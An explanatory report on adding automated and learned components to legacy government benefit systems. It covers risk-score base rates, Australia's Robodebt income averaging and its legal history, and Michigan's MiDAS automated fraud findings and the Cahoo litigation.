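# Adding machine learning to old rule-based government benefit and tax systems: what goes wrong and why

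## What does it mean to add a learned component to an old government system?

Governments pay unemployment insurance, food assistance, childcare support and tax refunds through software, much of it decades old. Old software that still does this work is called a legacy system, and it often runs on a mainframe (a large central computer). It stores a record for each person, and a part called the rules engine applies the written conditions of the law to that record, always giving the same answer for the same input. The system then sends out money or a bill.

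Over about the past fifteen years, agencies have attached newer automated parts to such systems to look for fraud, sort letters or process claims faster. Adding a new automated part to a legacy system without rebuilding the whole system is called a retrofit. Some of these parts are fixed formulas, while others are learned components, whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. One common kind of learned component is the risk score, a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud. Another is the large language model (LLM), which learns from text to read and write ordinary language.

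### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a shop worker in an American state loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. At intake she fills in a web form or telephones the agency, and sends proof of her wages. Many claims fail at this point. Missouri required applicants for food assistance to complete an interview, usually through a congested call centre, and *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) shows that nearly half of the state's rejections were due to a missed interview.

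A clerk then enters her answers, or the form saves them directly, in separate fields of the stored record: employer, dates, weekly earnings, and a code for why the job ended. The rules engine compares those fields with the legal conditions and calculates a weekly amount, and the payment goes out. An official letter, called a notice, explains the decision and how to challenge it.

Months later, her former employer's wage report may not match the earnings she declared. If the agency concludes that it overpaid her, it sends another notice and moves the claim into debt collection. Michigan gave claimants 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. After that, the state could demand the money with a penalty and interest, take claimants' tax refunds, and finally take part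 of their wages. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the 30 days had passed.

Every stage uses the output of the one before it, so a wrong date at intake can lead to a deduction from wages. Appeal is the only stage that reviews earlier ones, and it catches few errors. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

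### Where the new parts attach

Agencies attach new components at four places along this chain.

**Reading documents.** Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 25,000 letters a day that fit none of its standard forms. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a DWP public record from November 2025, describes a model that labels each letter with a theme, such as a change of address, and flags writers who may be at risk, for example of suicide. Staff then read the flagged letters. The department calls the model an LLM. It is BART, a 2019 design with about 406 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than current chatbots have, and here it only sorts text into categories. DWP states that the tool has no influence on entitlement. That is fair as far as the decision goes, but mislabelling a change-of-address letter can still cause the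 next notice to go to the old address.

Nevada and Michigan use AI to look for errors in food assistance cases. Nevada bought software from the analytics company SAS that gives each case a risk score, so that caseworkers can start with the cases most likely to contain errors. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with written rules and checks cases before approval. In three months it ran 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 in potential errors per review, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. Officials in both states say that people still make the decisions.

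In auto-adjudication, software issues a legally effective decision without a person deciding the case. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, issued fraud findings this way. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*).

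**Writing to claimants.** Axios also reports that some states are introducing chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Mistakes here are the hardest to trace, because someone who gets a wrong "no" from a chatbot may never apply, leaving no record to correct.

### The same small claim, handled three ways

The kind of component matters as much as its place in the system. Under an invented rule, the shop worker described earlier gets $300 a week, minus half of anything she earns above $100. She picks up two café shifts and earns $180.

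A rules engine takes the $180 from her record, halves the $80 above the limit and pays her $260 every time. If the answer is wrong, either somebody coded the rule wrongly or the record holds a wrong figure, and an official can find out which by checking the calculation by hand.

A risk score compares her record (a new employer, a sudden change in earnings, a form sent late) with past cases in which investigators found errors, and produces a number, say 0.73. It does not use the $260. The number describes records that resemble hers and does not show whether she made a mistake. She has no obvious way to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses the same figure in arguing that a person who learns that "your risk score was 0.73" cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it.

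If she writes a letter explaining that she worked the shifts one week and the café paid her the next, a language model turns it into an amount and a date for the record. The right date depends on whether the regulation counts earnings when people work or when they are paid, and the letter doesn't contain that rule. If the model picks the wrong week, the rules engine will apply its rules correctly to the wrong date. A slightly different wording of the same letter might also have produced a different date. Adding a model to the old system can therefore make a guess look like an exact calculation.

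### Why a decent detector mostly flags innocent people

A fraud detector added to a benefit system can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. If 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims would flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones.

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
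| Honest | 98,000 | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 6,500 | 93,500 |

Of the 6,500 people flagged, 4,900 (75%) are innocent, even though the detector's false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is only 5%. The two percentages differ because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the honest claimants is more people than the 1,600 fraudulent claimants it flags.

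In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of findings that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

Catching more fraud barely reduces the share of flagged people who are innocent. Even with *c* at 100%, 4,900 of the 6,900 people flagged, or 71%, would be innocent. The false positive rate has to drop below about 1.6% before most flagged cases are actual fraud.

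The detector is still a good tool for ordering a queue. A caseworker who opens flagged files finds fraud in one out of four, compared with one in fifty for files picked at random. But 4,900 honest people are also checked, with whatever delay and worry each check brings. If the same output were used to decide cases, it would produce 4,900 false accusations. Using it only to prompt checks can still affect many people. Big Issue reports that poor algorithmic judgement led to wrongful investigations of about 200,000 people in Britain for housing benefit fraud and error.

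### Why agencies add parts instead of rebuilding

*Information Technology* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. They were between 23 and 60 years old. The Treasury's two ran on COBOL and assembly code, languages that fewer and fewer programmers know. State systems are in a similar condition. According to *Building Resilience* (2025), a plan for reforming US unemployment insurance, only 22 states had moved that programme off legacy mainframes by 2019.

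Rebuilding old government systems usually doesn't work, so a system's age alone is not a good reason to rebuild it. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three of the ten critical federal systems that GAO singled out in 2019. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on technology, and about 80% of that goes to running existing systems.

Procurement also favours patching old systems. Most states rely on a small group of contractors to build and run their Medicaid eligibility systems. One of them, Deloitte, holds contracts for benefit systems in at least 25 states, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. In 2010 Michigan's auditor found that the contractor had never passed on the skills the state needed to run its own system, though the state says it now can. Contracts also cap the hours or updates for each year, according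 to KFF Health News, so states have to choose which fixes to make. Federal funding does not obviously favour patching, since Washington pays 90% of the cost of developing a Medicaid eligibility system and 75% of the cost of running one, but deadlines do. When a 2025 federal law imposed new work requirements, Optum pledged discounts on a module for handling them, but Vermont found the product unworkable because it would mean "moving to a new system when we don't have to", according to KFF Health News's *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*.

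The same law explains much of the current interest in risk scores. It will require most states with high payment error rates in food assistance to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, which the federal government used to pay in full. The error rate includes both overpayments and underpayments. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, Blake notes, and the charges start at 6%. A tool that finds payment errors therefore pays for itself in a way that a tool for finding wrongly rejected families does not.

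"Modernizing in Place: Building an Intelligence Layer Around Human Services Systems", an article in the autumn 2026 issue of the American Public Human Services Association's *Policy & Practice*, uses the field's term for this approach in its title. Another article in the issue argues instead that AI-assisted programming can make it practical to replace old systems module by module. But replacing an old system does not solve the problems by itself. MiDAS, for example, came out of Michigan's project to modernise its unemployment system.

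### Specification, monitoring and rollback

Three safeguards recur throughout this subject, and the main cases lacked all of them in one form or another.

A specification states exactly what a component must decide, on what evidence and under which law. Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, had a faulty specification, which even perfect code would not have fixed. It relied on income averaging, which divides income for a long period evenly over shorter ones, although people's payments depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that averaging as the scheme used it gave inaccurate results and broke the rules for working out income.

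Monitoring means measuring a running system's errors so that someone with authority can act on them. It can start before launch, in shadow mode, where a component runs on live cases but its output affects nobody. Without monitoring, MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. When the state later reviewed 22,000 findings, 93% turned out not to involve fraud, Blake reports. A review of a few hundred findings in the first month would almost certainly have caught an error on that scale. Federal oversight remains limited. As of April 2026, GAO still listed as open a recommendation from *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that the Department of Labor measure how state unemployment systems perform.

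Rolling back a component means switching it off and undoing the decisions and collections it caused. Michigan was slow to undo them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that the state ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept garnishing the wages of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. Mendyk had misreported her wages, which she said was a mistake, and later signed a settlement admitting fraud. The state did not reconsider her case until October 2016, after it had collected $5,983.71, and its letter with the new decision was returned as undeliverable.

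### What was learned in the three main cases

| Case | Country | Years | What the automation did | Was anything learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015 to 2019 | Compared declared income with tax data and calculated debts from averages | No. A fixed formula |
| MiDAS | United States (Michigan) | About 2013 to 2015 for automatic fraud findings | Turned mismatches in records into fraud findings and collections | No. Fixed logic trees decided fraud |
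| Childcare benefit | Netherlands | About 2013 to 2019 for the risk model | Scored applications to choose which ones officials checked | Yes, in selecting cases |

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the payments, dates Robodebt from its pilot in early 2015 to its last version in late 2019, and this report uses those dates.

Two of the three contained no learned decision. The Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the lawyer Raymond Sun makes the same point about Robodebt in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. They are still relevant because most of the harm happened after the calculation, in notices that people never saw, collection that started by default and appeals that came too late. A learned component feeds those same stages. Its errors are also harder to catch. Anybody with a set of payslips could check a Robodebt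 debt by hand, which nobody can do with a risk score, and the scheme still ran for more than four years.

The inquiry into Robodebt also drew this connection. It called for the risks of AI and automated systems to be "continually assessed and managed" and described Robodebt as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. That rigidity limits the comparison with learned systems. A fixed rule treats identical records identically, so one proven error exposes every other case like it. A learned score can absorb the habits of past investigators, and it can become less accurate as claimants' circumstances change. Robodebt and MiDAS offer no evidence about either problem. The Dutch case and the newer risk scores do offer evidence about learned selection, but Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch case offer none about software that writes to claimants.

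## How did Robodebt turn a yearly income figure into a debt?

Robodebt relied on income averaging because Australia sets unemployment benefit and similar payments by the fortnight, while employers reported wages to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments and later became Services Australia, designed the scheme in 2014 and ran it. Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law and policy, objected before the scheme began.

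### The calculation

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, gives the method in steps. The Royal Commission's own overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length, adds what happened when people did not answer. Put together, the process ran like this:

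1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for a person in a financial year.
2. Software divided that income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, or over a shorter period if the employer had given one.
3. The software compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Where the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and confirm or correct them.
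5. If the person did not reply, agreed with the tax figure or could not explain the difference, the software recalculated the benefit from the average. The department then demanded the difference back, often with a 10% penalty.

Let *Y* be the income for the period and *N* the number of fortnights in it. Let *B* be the full benefit, *F* the income a person may earn before the benefit falls, and *t* the share of each further dollar that comes off. Then, in simplified form:

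average income *a* = *Y* / *N*

allowed benefit = *B* − *t*(*a* − *F*), never below zero or above *B*

debt = benefit paid − allowed benefit, added up over the fortnights on benefit

In this invented example, a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13, with no other income. The benefit falls by half of any fortnightly income above $100. The worker's income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 500 − ½ × (1,000 − 100) = $50. Because the worker received $500, the formula gives an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. The worker owes nothing, but the demand, with the penalty, comes to $6,435.

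If the employer had reported that the job ended after 13 fortnights, the software would have spread the $26,000 over just those fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to tell the tax office which financial year the income was from.

An honest reply could also produce a debt. If the worker logged on and saw the correct employer and the correct total of $26,000, they would naturally confirm both. The Royal Commission found that people did this, and that nobody had warned them the department would then average the total and bill them.

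### Why uneven pay breaks the calculation

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. If their earnings vary, the answer can be too high or too low, as these three invented cases show. The cases use the benefit rules from the example above.

| Actual earnings | Benefit received | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | $500 for the last 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |
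| $1,000 every fortnight, reported as $600 | $250 every fortnight | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| $400 for 13 fortnights, then nothing, with no income reported | $500 every fortnight | $1,950 | $1,300 |

In the last case, averaging favours the person who did not report. The first $100 of income in a fortnight does not reduce the benefit, but someone with no income in half the fortnights cannot use that allowance in them. Averaging spreads the income out so that the allowance applies all year. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, noted in his report *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that averaging had helped some people with irregular income and overstated the debts of others.

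These errors don't cancel out, though, because people whose pay varies are most likely to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn less than their average. Averaging moves income from the months when a person was working to the months when they were not. The Human Services department had an estimate of the overall effect before launch. Its planning assumptions from December 2014 record that averaging raised debts by 13.06%, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That is a modest increase across the whole population, but it includes cases like the first row of the table, where the entire debt is fictitious.

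Australia's law aimed to support people in the fortnights when they earned little or nothing. Robodebt applied a yearly test to payments that people had already received under this fortnightly one. A government could choose to base benefits on yearly income, in which case the $1,000 average would be the correct figure and the worker in the example might have had no right to $500 a fortnight.

### What staff had done before

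Australian benefit agencies had already used tax data and income averaging for more than 30 years, a point the department's defenders stressed. Robodebt changed the work done before the averaging.

Under the old process, data matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones, according to Glenn. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to make the employer supply detailed pay records. Staff averaged income only when a full investigation had not produced fortnightly figures, and often the recipient agreed that the average reflected what they had earned. The anti-corruption commission found that this process had apparently overestimated income in few cases and had drawn few complaints, if any.

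Under Robodebt, the department stopped using its power to ask employers for information and left recipients to find the evidence themselves. Some had to account for pay from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters, to push people online.

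The department planned about 783,000 reviews for the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times the old number. It could only do so many because staff would not look at the file in most cases.

Moving the burden of proof mattered most for people who did not reply. Officers used to ask the employer when someone did not respond, but under Robodebt the person was given a debt. Many people had moved house since they last claimed, or no longer checked the government account where the department sent its notices. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most cases would end in averaging. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averages, 99,404 people in all.

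### The legal defect

Under the Social Security Act, income counts in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. A yearly total divided by 26 is not evidence of what a person earned in a given fortnight unless other evidence shows that their pay was steady.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the Australian government's most senior legal advisers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods that exactly matched those the employer had declared. Soon afterwards, the Federal Court made a declaration against the averaging method in a case called *Amato*. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had been setting aside debts on similar grounds for some time.

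The earlier practice could pass this test in some cases. If a recipient agreed that they had earned the same amount each fortnight, staff had the extra evidence. Robodebt treated the lack of an answer as that evidence.

To charge the 10% penalty, the department needed grounds to conclude that the person had failed to report a change in income. An average cannot show that somebody was overpaid, let alone that they broke a reporting rule. The Royal Commission found no sign that anybody had considered the penalty's legal basis when designing the scheme.

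Officials at Human Services argued in a June 2014 minute that legislation was "not a barrier" because section 1068-G8 of the Act allowed them to average income. They treated the restriction on averaging as departmental policy, which was easier to change than the law. Several of them seem to have believed this, and staff were already averaging as a last resort. But the department's own lawyers never properly tested the argument. Officials marked the legal risk as assessed and legislation as unnecessary on a checklist in a December 2014 draft of the proposal, but the anti-corruption commission found no evidence that any lawyer in the department had seen it. In January 2015 a member of staff drafted a direct question to the lawyers about using averaged income in the new process. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, told her to hold it. "I think we are very safe," he wrote, citing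 the policy advice they already had.

### How the warning disappeared from the proposal

The Department of Social Services had reached the opposite view by then. On 7 November 2014 one of its policy officials, David Mason, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that the resulting debts could be wrong and that the department could not defend them in a tribunal. He added that Human Services had the power to get the real figures from employers. On 18 December an in-house lawyer gave a more cautious one-sentence opinion that averaged debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either conclusion to Human Services before Christmas.

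Human Services received the objections in writing on 20 January 2015. Two days later, Andrew Whitecross of Social Services explained them on a conference call with Mark Withnell, the general manager for compliance at Human Services. Whitecross told him that averaging could only identify possible discrepancies, and only for people who had been on benefit for the whole period that the tax data covered. Staff would still need to find out when people had received the income. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this, but answered that the department lacked the staff to collect that information and would not achieve the estimated $1.2 billion in savings if it left out the doubtful cases.

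The call began at 1 pm. At 4:27 pm, Withnell sent his superior a revised attachment to the ministerial brief that no longer mentioned averaging or the need for new legislation.

Social Services insisted, and a line saying that legislative change would be needed went back into the brief that reached Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, in February. Morrison signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should keep working on the policy and legal changes. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that a few days later her counterpart at Human Services told her the minister wanted the scheme done without legislation. Wilson replied that the department could not change how it calculated income without legislation.

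On 27 February Withnell met two Social Services officials and told them that the revised scheme would not use averaging to calculate debts. Withnell admitted this in evidence and one of the officials confirmed it, though a colleague of Withnell's who was there did not remember it. After the meeting Withnell had the Cabinet proposal rewritten. The draft had explained that the department would spread tax office income equally over the period of employment. The new text stated that the approach "will not change how income is assessed", and the checklist stated that no legislation was needed.

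In early March, Social Services again asked for the proposal to mention legislation, but Human Services did not add it. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 as one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", and Ryman shared the concern but felt pressed for time.

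The deception was evident from the numbers in the proposal. The old and new drafts both included 866,857 reviews, and the estimated savings fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, that many reviews would have taken 43 years. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed that averaging had been removed. That reasoning is strong for the people who built the proposal but weaker for a minister or official who saw it among dozens of others, and it does not establish what each person intended.

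The anti-corruption commission reached narrower conclusions on that question. It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials, and that Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

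### How many people, and how much money

Starting in July 2015, the department tried the method by hand on about 100,000 discrepancies. It opened the online system to about 1,000 cases in July 2016, and in September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Glenn reported that by the end of 2016 the department had sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the online system.

Across the whole scheme, the government eventually agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people, roughly $2,000 each, and to write off $1.751 billion in debts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000, which presumably includes people who received a demand but paid nothing. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

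### What a proper specification would have required

In April 2017, amid many complaints, Glenn examined the system's rules and said he was satisfied that its debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS". He was right in the narrow sense that the software followed its rules. Given a yearly total of $26,000 and no reply, it would bill the worker in the example for exactly the amount those rules required. But checking the software against its rules could not show that the rules were wrong. The software also had coding faults, such as counting earnings twice when an employer's name differed between databases.

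A specification drawn from the Act would have settled five points differently.

| Point to settle | Robodebt's rule | A rule that fits the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which income counts | An equal share of the total for the period | Income the person earned, derived or received in that fortnight |
| What a mismatch with tax data means | A likely overpayment | A reason to look at the file |
| When staff may use an average | Whenever better figures are missing | When other evidence shows steady pay over exactly the dates the employer declared |
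| What happens if nobody replies | The department raises a debt | Staff ask the employer, and raise no debt if the evidence is still missing |
| When to add a penalty | Automatically, unless the person offers an excuse | After separate evidence that the person failed to report income |

All of this could have been worked out at the time, since Mason and Whitecross had between them covered the main points by January 2015. Writing the rules out in this form would also have settled whether the law needed to change, because each entry in the middle column needs a legal basis, and nobody could have supplied one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law to operate lawfully.

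A correct specification would probably have ended the project, at least at the size its designers wanted. Staff would have had to ask employers for pay records, and the planned savings depended on avoiding that work. There was also less money to find than the department assumed. It had already investigated the 20,000 most suspicious files for each year in question, and the Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of what people really owed.

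## How did Michigan's unemployment system turn a mismatch into a fraud finding?

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went beyond Robodebt's debt claims by accusing people of intentional fraud and adding a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits. It did this through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which replaced the agency's older software in October 2013.

Five former claimants sued, and their case produced the fullest public account of how MiDAS worked. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in December 2020 in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, also known as *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

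### From flag to collection

MiDAS ran on logic trees, fixed sequences of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A typical fraud case went as follows:

1. The software compared a claimant's record with what employers had reported and flagged a discrepancy. An employee could also open a case.
2. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire. Employees could do any of the other steps by hand, but only the software could do this one.
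3. If the claimant missed the deadline or chose certain answers, the logic tree led to a finding of intentional fraud. The software usually issued these findings at night.
4. The software sent two notices and a bill. One notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, and the other accused the claimant of misleading the agency or concealing information. Both had the same title and form number. The bill demanded the overpaid benefits plus the penalty.
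5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, collection began, ending if necessary with deductions from wages.

Each time a case moved from one stage to the next, MiDAS logged either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant that the software had moved it. Employees opened both cases against Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, and the software then took each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Employees who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees, so the outcome would have been the same.

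### Patti Jo Cahoo's $7,095

The case is named for Patti Jo Cahoo, who received unemployment benefits from January to June 2013. She had chosen to get her notices online. Her former employer, the staffing company Randstad, told the agency that she had left voluntarily, which would have made her ineligible.

In May 2014, ten months after Cahoo's last benefit week, an examiner opened a fraud case. The software posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not reply. Because she had not answered, the agency found in May 2015 that she had committed fraud.

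The bill listed $7,095 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $28,380, four times as much. Together they come to $35,475, although the total printed in the opinion is $34,475.

Cahoo was partly at fault for missing the messages, since an agency can reasonably expect people to read what it sends them. She admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. She guessed that she might owe $12,000 and found the real figure when she checked her credit report. But an unanswered email in 2014 is very weak evidence that she had lied about why she left a job in January 2013. She could also have been wrong about the reason without lying, since people often disagree with their employers about whether they quit.

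### Silence as proof of intent

Claimants who used the website had 10 days to answer the questionnaire, and those who used paper had 14. After that, the agency treated them as having knowingly and intentionally misled it.

Many people had little reason to watch for a message. According to the claimants' complaint in *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc*, as summarised by Lawson (2018), MiDAS went back through six years of claims, so it sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had long since ended. Some questionnaires went to dormant online accounts and others to old addresses.

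Failing to answer the questionnaire is evidence of fraud only if people who lied are less likely to answer than people who did not. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom lied, and 60% of both the liars and the honest people don't reply. Of the 600 people who don't reply, 540 are honest, which is 90%, the same share as among everyone flagged. Even if 90% of the liars didn't reply, 540 of the 630 people who failed to reply, or 86%, would be honest.

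Answering the questionnaire did not always help either. It was multiple choice, and some options led to a fraud finding even when the claimant also indicated they had not given false information on purpose. Hyon Pak, another of the five, had answered three questionnaires within days in 2012, before MiDAS existed. He ignored two more that he took for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS, and about four hours later the software closed the cases with four fraud findings. The agency eventually reversed them.

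The federal appeals court that heard part of the case saw more protection in the process. In its 2023 ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the court noted that claimants could add a written statement and evidence to the questionnaire, had 30 days to protest, and could then appeal through several levels. These rights were useful to claimants who saw the notices in time, but a written statement could not change the result of a logic tree unless an employee read it.

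Michigan's fraud penalty was for people who had misled the agency on purpose. MiDAS could compare two wage figures and check whether a form had come back, but Lawson found that it had no programming to determine whether a claimant intended to mislead. The agency therefore had no basis for accusing people of fraud in the cases the software decided. MiDAS already put the overpayment and the fraud accusation in separate notices, so the agency could still have sent the first to recover the money and held back the second until someone had looked into intent.

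### Income spreading

Some of the overpayments were also fictitious. Michigan paid benefits by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. According to the complaint, MiDAS averaged a person's income over every week of the quarter, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. Michigan called this income spreading, and it was similar to Robodebt's averaging of annual income.

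The shop worker in the earlier invented example gets $300 a week, minus half of anything she earns above $100. Suppose she earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Her employer reports $7,800 for the quarter, which averages $600 a week over 13 weeks. At that income her benefit would be 300 − ½ × (600 − 100) = $50, so the formula produces an overpayment of $250 for each of the seven weeks, or $1,750. A fourfold penalty adds $7,000, so she is billed $8,750 although she owes nothing.

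Michigan spread income over a quarter, while Robodebt often used a full year, so spreading could not move income as far in Michigan. Michigan's penalty more than offset this advantage, because Robodebt usually added 10% to a false debt and Michigan could add 400%.

Cole's second case is an example of spreading. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June 2014, a whole calendar quarter, and that it had overpaid her by $362 each week. It billed her for $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties.

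A fixed salary could also produce thirteen weeks of identical earnings, and Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement while she was in bankruptcy. So the pattern is good evidence of spreading but does not prove that she was innocent. Lawson thought the record contained evidence that the agency had flagged her claim because of what he called its "arbitrary" spreading policy.

### Who wrote the rules

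The agency wrote the logic trees. Clayton Tierney, who directed the modernisation project, testified that the agency alone controlled them. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its off-the-shelf product, GenTax, and coded the trees into it. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, helped write the request for proposals, which set out the state's requirements for bidders. It then ran the project office and advised the agency on fraud.

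| Organisation | Its job | What it contributed to the fraud findings |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment Insurance Agency | Set policy and ran the system | Wrote the logic trees, approved the forms and adopted income spreading |
| CSG | Consultant and project manager | Recommended income spreading, and a questionnaire with fewer answers that cleared the claimant |
| FAST | Software developer | Coded the trees and built the templates for questionnaires and notices |
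| SAS | Supplier of separate fraud-detection software | Sent the agency alerts from June 2015 |

CSG told the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. It also suggested removing options such as the one asking whether an overpayment had resulted from a mistake. But it advised the agency to make clear that the questionnaire was about fraud, to state how much money was at stake, and to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended.

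CSG recommended spreading income only when the employer had not responded and the claimant had given no credible earnings information. Before Robodebt, Australian staff had similarly used averaging as a last resort. If the complaint is right about how MiDAS worked, Michigan, like Australia, began using this method routinely.

The agency did not follow the advice to make its forms clearer. The old questionnaire had stated the facts behind the accusation and warned that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did neither. In March 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the old system had given claimants adequate notices and had required human discretion. MiDAS fully replaced that system instead of retrofitting it, and was worse in these respects.

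The request for proposals helps explain why. It required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and issue decisions automatically when someone had not answered a questionnaire. Michigan law at the time required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. Lawson thought it obvious that MiDAS was not such a representative. The agency maintained that federal rules did not stop it from automating these decisions.

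FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. But it had agreed to supply templates that complied with federal and state delivery requirements, and witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the wording. Lawson left that question for trial.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency who later ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees because findings needed to rest on substantial evidence, and that the agency ignored him. His account needs some caution, because he was a defendant and the record does not show which director he warned. He also never reviewed whether income spreading was legal. Tierney testified to having looked into, with Geskey, whether the agency treated every overpayment as fraud, and said they "did not find that to be the case".

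### Did any part of the system learn from data?

The separate product from SAS was the part of Michigan's fraud detection most likely to have used machine learning, if any part did. State officials said it would catch fraudulent claims before the agency paid them, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013).

The contract, part of the Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Change Notice Number 13 to Contract Number 071B3200061* (2017), shows that the state ordered machine learning or something close to it. The software had to use written rules, predictive analytics and anomaly detection, which looks for records that depart from the usual pattern. It also had to look for suspicious links between people, employers and addresses. SAS was to configure the predictive models on Michigan's own data, and investigators would record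 how each case ended to make later alerts more accurate. But the contract also required that staff be able to set the weights in the scores by hand, and a score weighted that way is not learned from data.

The agency seems to have used something simpler. When the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claim against SAS in August 2020, it found that the agency had defined what it considered suspicious and SAS had set up its software to look for it, which sounds like written rules. The agency used the software's alerts to decide which cases to investigate first. SAS's software did not decide cases, set penalties or collect money.

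The SAS software also started too late to have caused most of the harm. It went live on 11 June 2015, when MiDAS had already been running for some 20 months, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings 11 weeks later, on 28 August. The agency had made its fraud findings against all five claimants before the SAS software started.

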